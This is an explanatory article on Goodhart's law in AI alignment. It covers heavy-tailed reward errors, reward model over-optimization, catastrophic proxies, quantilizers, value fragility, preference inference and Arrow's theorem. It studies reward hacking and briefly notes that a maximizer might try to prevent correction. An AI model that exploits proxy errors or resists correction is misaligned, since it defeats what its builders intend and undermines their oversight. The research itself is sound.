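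*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves the same patterns for a goal G that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a discrepancy that is independent of G. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of G rises and then levels off if the discrepancy is exponentially distributed. If the discrepancy follows a power law, the expected value of G rises and then drops sharply to its level before any selection.

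For cases like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, a builder following this rule should keep at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule assumes a goal with an upper limit. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail. In one example where the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the harm begins only when the builder keeps about one option in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between the proxy M and the goal G among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection tightens, so the proxy becomes more reliable.

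### When errors depend on the goal

If a proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting options that meet a minimum proxy score can't do worse on average than choosing at random. A better option needs a smaller error to reach the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Selection can still waste effort or undo the gains of milder selection, but it can do worse on average than no selection only if the errors depend on the goal.

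Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case of this kind. The goal has a minimum of 0 and averages 1, and the discrepancy tends to be larger for worse options. Its overall distribution is a power law with scale η, the smallest value it can take, and shape b, so that P(ξ > x) = (η/x)^(b−1). As m grows, the expected goal among options that score above m approaches

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

Selection therefore drives the goal towards its minimum. The formula is accurate only for large m. With η = 1 and b = 3, it gives 0.01 at m = 10, but the expected goal in the model is about 0.14, because a few options reach that score by being very good. By m = 20 such options hardly matter, and the formula and the model both give about 0.0025.

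A larger b makes the tail lighter but also makes the goal fall faster. In this model, when large errors are rarer, a large error is stronger evidence that the option is bad. A builder who knew only how heavy the tail was would misjudge which proxy was safer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, but their tails are heavier for worse options, and the goal has no lower limit. As selection on the proxy tightens, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. Checking the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

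Strong optimization can do harm even when errors have light tails. In the earlier example, where normal errors were widest for the worst options, strong enough selection picked those options.

### Why staying close to the original model may not help

Developers of language models often try to prevent this by limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point. They train it to earn high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. They also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. They hope the reward model is accurate for outputs like those it learned from, so a model that stays close to the original can't exploit its errors.

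Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the KL penalty can fail if rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model produces an output with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and training raises that probability to 10/t. If t is a million, the trained model produces such outputs once in 100,000 times, which adds at least 10 to its average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, raising it to 10/t would produce a KL divergence of about 10. As t increases, the divergence approaches zero for the heavy tail but stays near 10 for the light one.

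If the enormous rewards are errors, the trained model scores very high but is about as useful as it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although their definition requires only that the trained model be no better than the original. If the original model is harmless, the developers have wasted their effort but may not have caused a disaster.

The theorem shows only that models with high reward, low divergence and no improvement exist. Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that selecting for higher and higher scores raises the expected true value without limit if the errors are independent of the goal, the tails of the errors fall faster than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit.

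A builder could remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, which works in some cases. Researchers who train systems on Atari games routinely limit each reward to between −1 and 1. But capping can introduce a new error when the outcomes themselves have heavy tails, as financial returns do. A trading system with capped rewards could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

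### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail because it omits part of the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this in 2020 by treating human value as a combination of attributes that compete for limited resources. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues found conditions under which every proxy that lacks one attribute is catastrophic.

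For example, suppose a system divides 100 hours between speed and safety, and its true value is ln(speed hours) + ln(safety hours). An even split is worth about 7.8. If the proxy counts only speed, the system keeps moving hours away from safety. The true value drops to about 4.6 with one hour left for safety and about 0 with a hundredth of an hour, and it falls without limit as safety time approaches zero. Besides the omission, this result requires that the attributes compete and that losing the last of one greatly reduces the true value. If safety took no time away from speed, or if the first few hours provided all the safety anyone needed and the system had to spend those hours anyway, the omission would do little harm.

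Reviewing the result in 2026, Neth found it insightful but objected that it covers only one kind of proxy. A simplified proxy might include every attribute that people care about and still differ from their values in other ways. Cross and colleagues follow up on this suggestion by studying proxies that increase with every attribute but weigh the attributes differently than people do.

Such a proxy scores an option higher whenever one attribute improves and no other gets worse. Its best option therefore lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one attribute means worsening another. Cross and colleagues prove that if some option on the frontier is very bad by human standards, there is a proxy of this kind whose optimum is that option. In their example, a restaurant's AI optimizes a proxy that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it sacrifices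 satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

How much value people lose when an AI optimizes a proxy depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose people value 2a + b and an AI maximizes a + 2b. If a and b must add up to at most 1, the AI chooses all b and no a, and people get half of what they could have had. If the limit is instead a² + b² ≤ 1, which makes extreme mixtures less attractive, people get 80%. Cross and colleagues find that a proxy with all the right attributes can lead to the worst outcome only when the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

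### The thin spike

Cross and colleagues also ask whether a test of a proxy's accuracy could rule out disaster. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it hard enough always reduces human value to its lowest possible level. Their first model has finitely many states and a test that limits the share of states on which the AI's values differ from human ones.

In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight or make it turn. If both trains turn, they crash.

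| Trains that turn | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, but it chooses the crash. If people regard no state as perfect, one error is always enough to cause such a failure, so the test has to require agreement on every state. With 20 switches, that means more than a million states.

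The requirement is less strict if people would be fully satisfied with many states. A catastrophic proxy has to misjudge all of them, because otherwise the AI could pick a perfect one. If 30 states out of 100 are perfect and the others vary in value, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 31. A proxy that is wrong about fewer states may still lead to a fairly bad outcome.

Such a test allows the AI's values to differ from human ones by more than a tolerance α on less than a share β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test however small α and β are. The idea is to add a thin spike to the human value function at its worst point.

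1. Let each state be a number x between 0 and 1, and let its human value also be x. The worst state is 0.
2. Let the AI's value start at 1 when x = 0 and fall in a straight line to 0 at x = 0.001. This is the spike.
3. From there, let the AI's value rise in a straight line to 0.99 at x = 1.
4. The two functions differ by more than 0.01 only on the spike, which covers a thousandth of the states. But the AI's highest value is now at x = 0, so a perfect optimizer chooses the worst state.

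For a stricter test, the spike can be narrower and the difference elsewhere smaller.

The outcome depends heavily on how hard the AI searches. If it draws 1,000 random states and picks the one it values most, it has only about a 1% chance of landing on the spike. Otherwise it usually finds a state worth about 0.999, so the proxy looks excellent. If it draws a million, it will almost certainly find the tip of the spike, which is worth almost nothing.

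Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy. They call the proxy in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over proxies. They consider one that gives more weight to simple functions, since neural networks seem to be biased towards them, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. The theorem also assumes that the test samples states at random from a continuous distribution. A tester who knew the worst state could check it directly and rule out this particular spike, but a spike right beside it would be nearly as bad.

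### What happened in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

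In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. Some gain can therefore remain well past the peak. If 100 samples gave the best result, the first curve would not return to zero until about 5 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

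Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. Independent normal errors would not explain it, because the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy score. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then produce answers far longer than any in the data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimization.

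These experiments used language models of the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model was itself an imperfect substitute for people. The experiments show that over-optimization occurs under ordinary training methods and that its size depends on the proxy. The fitted curves eventually fall without limit, but the data don't extend far enough to show whether real scores would.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails could be responsible. They had two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion, each score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the scores appeared to follow a roughly normal distribution. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for the model-written texts, which are closer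 to what developers use it to score, showed no sign of a heavy tail.

Random samples reveal little about very rare outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for the strings that Starling would score highest. A language model that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it doesn't exclude a heavy tail further out. It also measured the tail of the reward, not of the errors, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the errors have light tails.

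Kwa and colleagues think the gold scores most likely fell, despite the apparently light tails, because the errors depend on the goal. Pushing a model towards answers that the proxy overrates may also push it towards features that people dislike. They also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in the public models, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails.

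Heavy tails may be more common when a system changes its environment. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the user has already seen. Their proxy measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated this shift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best had a true score of 56,539. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. This is a toy model, and they don't regard it as compelling evidence about real services. But it shows that selecting for a measure that correlates well with the goal can lead to one of the worse options when the measure doesn't fully account for a feedback loop.

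### Errors that do no harm

Not every error in a proxy matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient methods, which train a model by making outputs with above-average rewards more likely. An output the model hardly ever produces contributes very little to this process, so a wrong reward for it usually has little effect. Their proof holds even if the training method takes every possible output into account.

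This result is reassuring about thin spikes, which by construction cover very few options. But the guarantee covers only outputs whose probability at the start of training was below a certain limit. That limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the result protects moderate training much better than very long training.

Some errors in a proxy even speed up training. Suppose one answer deserves a reward of 1, another deserves 0.8, and all the rest deserve −1. If the model starts out much more likely to give the second answer than the first, training with accurate rewards first concentrates on the second and can stay there for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the second answer −1 avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The benefit is only in speed, because the accurate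 rewards also rank the best answer first.

They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following only one sometimes led the model to learn just the easy one, while rewarding only complete success led it to learn both.

The theory assumes a simplified model with exact updates and a single prompt. Shang and colleagues used it to design measures of reward-model accuracy that ignore some of the harmless errors, and tested them with 13 reward models and four language models. The new measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers therefore can't yet reliably identify a good proxy before training on it, even though they can say in principle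 which errors are harmless.

### Limiting the optimization

If strong optimization turns rare errors into common outcomes, a builder can optimize less. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of options, such as the plans a careful person might come up with. It then ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, where q might be 1%.

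Quantilizers come with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about tails or about how the errors depend on the goal. Each option in the top share becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other option becomes impossible. No option's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

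Suppose one plan in a million from the base distribution would cause a disaster. If those plans score highest on the proxy, a perfect optimizer always picks one. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. This bound holds even if the builder doesn't know which plans are disastrous or why.

In the thin spike example, the same quantilizer has about a 0.2% chance of landing on the spike, and the state it chooses is worth about 0.99 on average, compared with 0 for a perfect optimizer.

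The first drawback of this safety is a weaker result when the proxy is good. In the normal case with equal variances, a random choice from the top 1% is worth 1.88 on average, compared with 3.44 for the best of a million. The loss is greater for tasks that need something exceptional. If only one plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses such a plan at most once in ten billion tries.

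The guarantee also depends on disasters being rare in the base distribution. If 5% of ordinary plans are disastrous, multiplying by 100 gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. The factors also multiply over a series of choices. A system that makes ten decisions with q = 10% can make a particular combination of them ten billion times as likely, so harm that arises only from the combination could become much more common.

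Another approach is to let the system optimize, but penalize it for departing from the behaviour on which people have checked the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under a reference system, and let P be the improvement in the proxy. The true reward then improves by at least

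rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

with both rewards in units of their standard deviation under the reference system. The quantity χ² is a measure of how far the new system's behaviour has moved. If r = 0.9 and P = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 when χ² is 2, and only 0.03 when it is 5. When χ² is 10, the formula gives −0.41, so it no longer excludes harm.

χ² divergence responds to rare, extreme outputs much more strongly than KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example where the KL divergence was 0.0003, χ² would be about 100 million. But the guarantee holds only if the reference system at least occasionally does everything the new system does. For behaviour that the reference system never shows, the correlation provides no information about the true reward, which could be arbitrarily low.

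A builder who uses any of these methods gives up some performance for safety. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers partly because they might be easier to redirect after people notice a mistake, whereas a maximizer could try to prevent the correction.

### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worth almost nothing. For example, if those values lacked only our dislike of boredom, people might replay a single ideal experience forever. He has also suggested that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced from it would drop rapidly.

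Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing to a formal argument for this view. Two sets of values may agree about familiar situations, but an extreme optimizer searches a far larger space of options, where they may disagree. If they do, the option that is best by the slightly wrong values is no better by the right ones than an option picked at random. A random arrangement of matter contains nothing people care about, so the result would be worthless.

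In what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, strong optimization of a proxy returns the goal to its average under the base distribution. How bad that is depends on the base distribution. A language model would give answers like those of the original model, while a system that rearranges all the matter within reach would leave a dead universe. The argument for fragility therefore requires both that the correlation between proxy and goal breaks down and that almost all the available options are worthless.

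Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, and says its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He also asks why the argument wouldn't apply between people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. If tiny differences in values are always fatal under extreme optimization, hardly anyone could trust anyone else with the future.

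Carlsmith himself expects that many people would do much better than that if they were in charge. If he is right, values can differ somewhat without disaster, and finding out why would help show which differences in an AI's values would matter. One possible reason is that some desires saturate: once a person has enough of something, more of it adds little, so they have less reason to sacrifice everything else for it. He points out that builders could try to give an AI such desires too.

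### What a builder can measure

Some of these results are unavoidable if their premises hold. In a continuous world, a test that samples states at random and allows any error will pass at least one catastrophic proxy. If independent errors have a much heavier tail than the goal, strong enough selection brings no benefit. But whether a particular proxy's errors have a heavy tail, and whether they are larger for worse options, depends on the proxy and the options it scores, and can differ between two reward models trained for the same job.

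The most direct way to find out whether selection has gone too far is to select at several strengths and have careful reviewers judge the results. In the example with good and bad options and power-law errors, about 100 judgements at each level would probably be enough to show that the share of good options was 80% above a score of 2 but only 55% above a score of 10. This check doesn't require knowing the shape of the tail. It works only if the reviewers can recognize a good option and a bad one does no damage before they judge it.

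Testing also provides evidence only about the optimization strengths tested. A flaw that affects one option in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a million samples, but a system that searches a trillion options will find it. A builder can rely on measurements if the system never optimizes harder in use than in testing, but otherwise has to assume something about the part of the tail the tests did not reach.

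## Whether a goal can be fully specified

To build a system that optimizes the true goal instead of a proxy, people would have to infer from someone's behavior what they want, give the system enough information about those wants, and combine the wants of people who disagree. Each task has its own impossibility theorems, each with its own premises.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A single action can fit two opposite goals, depending on what the person believes. For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two missing tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding, so the better hand takes the money. Perhaps she wants to win the money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and has guessed from his manner that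 he holds the tens.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses this example and proves a much more general result. It describes a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases as well as their intelligence. To make the observer's task easier, the paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation and only has to find the planner and reward function behind that behaviour.

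Any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. Here are four explanations:

- She prefers tea and is good at getting what she wants.
- She prefers coffee, but she is perfectly anti-rational and always does whatever serves her goals worst.
- She has no preferences and simply acts this way.
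- Her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does.

Watching her in more situations wouldn't help, since all four explanations can match her behaviour in every one.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. The explanation without preferences consists of the behaviour plus a reward that is always zero, which makes it about as simple as possible. The anti-rational explanation adds only two minus signs to the rational one, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R either.

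They also argue that the correct explanation is more complicated than the empty one, because it would have to record how strong each bias is and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They don't prove this conjecture, but the tie between R and −R doesn't depend on it.

The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negating a reward function take little code. A builder could hardly make use of a specially designed language, since designing it would require already knowing the correct explanation.

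Suppose an AI can't tell whether R or −R is correct, and the results it can achieve range from −1 to 1 as measured by R. If it chooses an action worth v under R, it falls short of the best possible result by 1 − v if R is correct and by 1 + v if −R is correct. These shortfalls add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. No action can therefore guarantee a shortfall of less than 1, which is half the largest possible shortfall. This doesn't show how often the AI would guess wrong.

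### Assumptions that break the tie

Observers can choose between these explanations by assuming something about how people plan. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to e raised to the option's value. If the woman takes tea 88% of the time and coffee 12%, the ratio is about 7.3, so tea is worth about ln 7.3, or 2, more to her than coffee. An observer who assumed the reverse, that people choose worse options more often, would conclude that coffee is worth about 2 more to her than tea. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as rational, and prove that observers can't infer them from behaviour alone.

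Noisy rationality is too simple a model because it treats mistakes as random, whereas people make the same mistakes repeatedly. It would imply that a smoker who tries to quit every day and fails wants to keep smoking. Some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Others start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit how people behave. A builder could also measure someone's biases on tasks with a known goal, such as a game with a score, and assume that the same biases apply elsewhere.

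The theorem still applies when we ask people what they want, because their answers are behaviour too, and a person who claims to want tea might be lying. But asking lets us make the good assumption that people usually mean what they say.

Another approach is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone who read the program could tell which goal she had, provided the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. To do the same with a human brain, someone would first have to work out what its activity represents.

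People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A builder can give an AI similar assumptions. The theorem only rules out learning goals from behaviour and simplicity alone, and nobody has to rely on those alone. The remaining risk is that the assumptions are wrong in a way that no observation of behaviour would reveal. People's assumptions also differ. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways.

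### How much information a safe goal requires

Even if builders knew exactly what people wanted, they would still have to convey it to the system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a lower bound on the information this takes. In their model, each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, regardless of how it came about. The builders fix a proxy reward in advance. A very capable AI then learns how its environment works and does whatever earns the highest proxy reward on average.

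Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average result from a system that knows nothing about either the goal or its environment. For example, a humanoid robot with random network weights would probably fall over and leave the world about as good as it was. The primordial value is the best average result from a highly capable system that optimizes a reward unrelated to what people want. A robot controlled by such a system might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

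They assume that the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls, on average, below a safety threshold s that lies between the two. Their Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to reach this threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))].

The baseline term q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the primordial result. The attainability p measures how reliably a capable AI could bring about any one exact outcome. For each outcome, Marklund and colleagues take the AI's best chance of producing it, averaged over the environments the AI might be in. p is the highest of these averages.

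The paper explains the proof with a special case that can be pictured as a building with a million rooms. Each room contains many options, 1% of which are safe. The builders rate every option, and then the AI enters a random room and takes the highest-rated option. If the ratings contain no information, the AI chooses a safe option 1% of the time.

Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per room, which is the value of the bracket when s = 0.5 and q = 0.01. The builders don't know which room the AI will enter, and knowing what is safe in one room doesn't help them with the others, so they need at least 2.33 million bits for the whole building. Concentrating on half of the rooms would take more information, an average of about 3.2 bits per room across the building, because the builders would have to make those rooms 99% safe.

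With these inputs, the minimum is about 0.29 megabytes, or roughly the text of a short novel. Other inputs give very different amounts.

| Attainability p | Minimum if q = 0.01 | Minimum if q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.29 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.29 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

These are lower bounds, so a safe proxy might need much more information. Marklund and colleagues call the required information "astronomical", but the formula supports that only for some inputs. The minimum is inversely proportional to p, while making q ten thousand times smaller only roughly quadruples it.

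The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to write down, and the paper suggests that the builders would have to specify millions or billions of these outcomes. However, the theorem concerns the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking one out takes less than seven bits, even if its description fills a hard disk. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in two to the power of eight trillion were safe.

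### A little optimization

A proxy that contains too little information to be safe under full optimization can still be useful if the AI optimizes it less. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the goal or the environment. They then let the AI choose a mixture of policies that maximizes

λ × average proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting mixture.

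The KL divergence is a penalty, as in language model training. The number λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the AI keeps the starting mixture, and a larger λ gives the proxy more influence over its choice.

The theorem shows that for any amount of information above zero, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount, and some λ above zero, that together give a better average result than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

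The proof uses a proxy made of random noise plus a small number η times the true reward. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward at first increases at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the starting policies. For example, suppose the AI starts with two equally likely policies, with true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. The variance is 0.01, so if η is 0.1, setting λ to 0.1 raises the average from 0.5 to about 0.5001.

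The theorem therefore guarantees some improvement, but it may be tiny. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so builders who already have a proxy would still have to find out whether it correlates with the goal and how much optimization it can withstand.

### Goals that builders can correct

Theorem 1 assumes that the builders fix the proxy before the AI learns about its environment, which is why they need information about a million rooms in the room example. If the AI could enter a room, look around and then ask for advice, 2.33 bits might be enough. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that builders could do better by updating the proxy as they watch the AI act, or by having the AI ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

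Builders can therefore choose to avoid this premise, but only if the AI waits for the answer and accepts it, and people recognize a dangerous option before the AI acts on it. Neither condition is certain with a system much more capable than its builders. A question also comes too late to correct a plan that has already done irreversible damage.

Builders can also reward actions instead of outcomes, for example by training a system to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues point out that this gives up much of the benefit of superintelligence. A builder can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but nobody can demonstrate the necessary actions. They claim that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development, but note that a model whose weights are fixed after training isn't explicitly optimizing an objective over outcomes. Whether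 it behaves as if it were is an open question.

### Values with a pattern

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, we would learn nothing about one future from knowing that an otherwise identical future with one fewer tree is wonderful. Real values are highly structured, and a short rule such as "don't kill anyone" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

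Marklund and colleagues partly address this in a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells that the AI knows in advance. All outcomes in a cell are equally good, but the value of one cell gives no information about the value of another. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell instead of one exact outcome.

They argue that this need not reduce the required information much, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. If either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching a particular outcome in it. This may be true of small cells. But if a cell contains 1,000 outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that the AI can reach at least one of them is about one in 1,000. The minimum information required then falls from 0.29 megabytes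 to about 291 bytes.

Since p is the highest attainability of any cell, one cell that the AI can always reach reduces the minimum to 2.33 bits. For example, an AI can presumably always do nothing. If all the futures in which it does nothing were equally good, they could form such a cell. The theorem would then no longer show that safety takes much information, though a system that always did nothing would be useless.

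The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the AI can bring about. But people developed their values in the world where the AI will act, and they already know a good deal about which ordinary futures are acceptable, knowledge the theorem leaves out. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, so their results don't yet show how many bits human values would require.

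### What human text provides

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before developers train them to pursue any particular goal. The gigabyte of Wikipedia in the compression competition shrank to about 111 million bytes, some 380 times the 2.33 million bits in the room example. Most of those bits have nothing to do with what people value, but developers train models on far more text than that gigabyte. The amount of available information is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for moderate inputs to Theorem 1.

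The theorem concerns how much information about people's goals the proxy contains, not how much the AI knows. An AI that maximized clicks on a website would have a very poor proxy even if it understood human values perfectly. Developers can get more of what an AI knows about people's goals into the proxy by building the reward model from a pretrained language model, so that its judgements draw on what it learned from text.

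In principle, developers could specify a goal by pointing to a concept the model has already learned. Picking one concept from a list of a million takes only about 20 bits. But the model must have learned the right concept, and that concept must remain accurate in situations unlike any that people have written about.

Text doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because writing is behaviour too. A model could predict every sentence people write without determining whether they want what they claim to want. But human writing is full of the assumptions needed to resolve the ambiguity. Novels and letters describe people who regret a choice, give in to temptation or fail at something they meant to do. A model that learns to predict such passages also learns how people usually separate a wish from a mistake. Developers still have to make the system rely on those judgements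 when it acts, and decide whose judgements to use when writers disagree.

### Combining rankings

An AI that affects many people needs a way to handle their disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces the difficulty through an example in which three people rank options A, B and C. Suppose the three people share a household robot, and the options are cleaning, cooking and gardening.

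| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleaning | Cooking | Gardening |
| 2 | Cooking | Gardening | Cleaning |
| 3 | Gardening | Cleaning | Cooking |

Two of the three people in the household prefer cleaning to cooking, two prefer cooking to gardening, and two prefer gardening to cleaning. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever task the robot does, most of the household would prefer another.

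In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. He considered procedures that take each person's ranking and produce a ranking for the group. If there are at least three options and more than one person, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
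- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's strict preferences always decide the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

The last condition is the most controversial, and a common voting method violates it. Suppose five people each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, so B wins with seven points to A's six. If those two change their ranking to B, A, C, then A wins with eight points to B's seven, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

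### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His theorem need not apply if people can also state how strongly they prefer an option and compare those strengths with one another's. For example, the three people in the household might rate the robot's tasks from 0 to 10.

| Person | Cleaning | Cooking | Gardening |
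|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 12 |

Cooking now wins, and there is no circle. But if person 3 feels everything twice as strongly as the others, doubling that row makes cleaning win with 26 points, against 22 for gardening and 19 for cooking. Someone has to decide how the scales compare, and as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer.

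The theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any way. Suppose the household is choosing a temperature, and its members want 18, 20 and 23 degrees. If each person always prefers temperatures closer to their favourite, a majority prefers 20 degrees to anything warmer and to anything colder. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting yields a consistent ranking when preferences have this form, called single-peaked. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the preferences in the circular example are not single-peaked however the options are arranged along a line. Many practical choices lie along a line, but choices that involve several values often don't.

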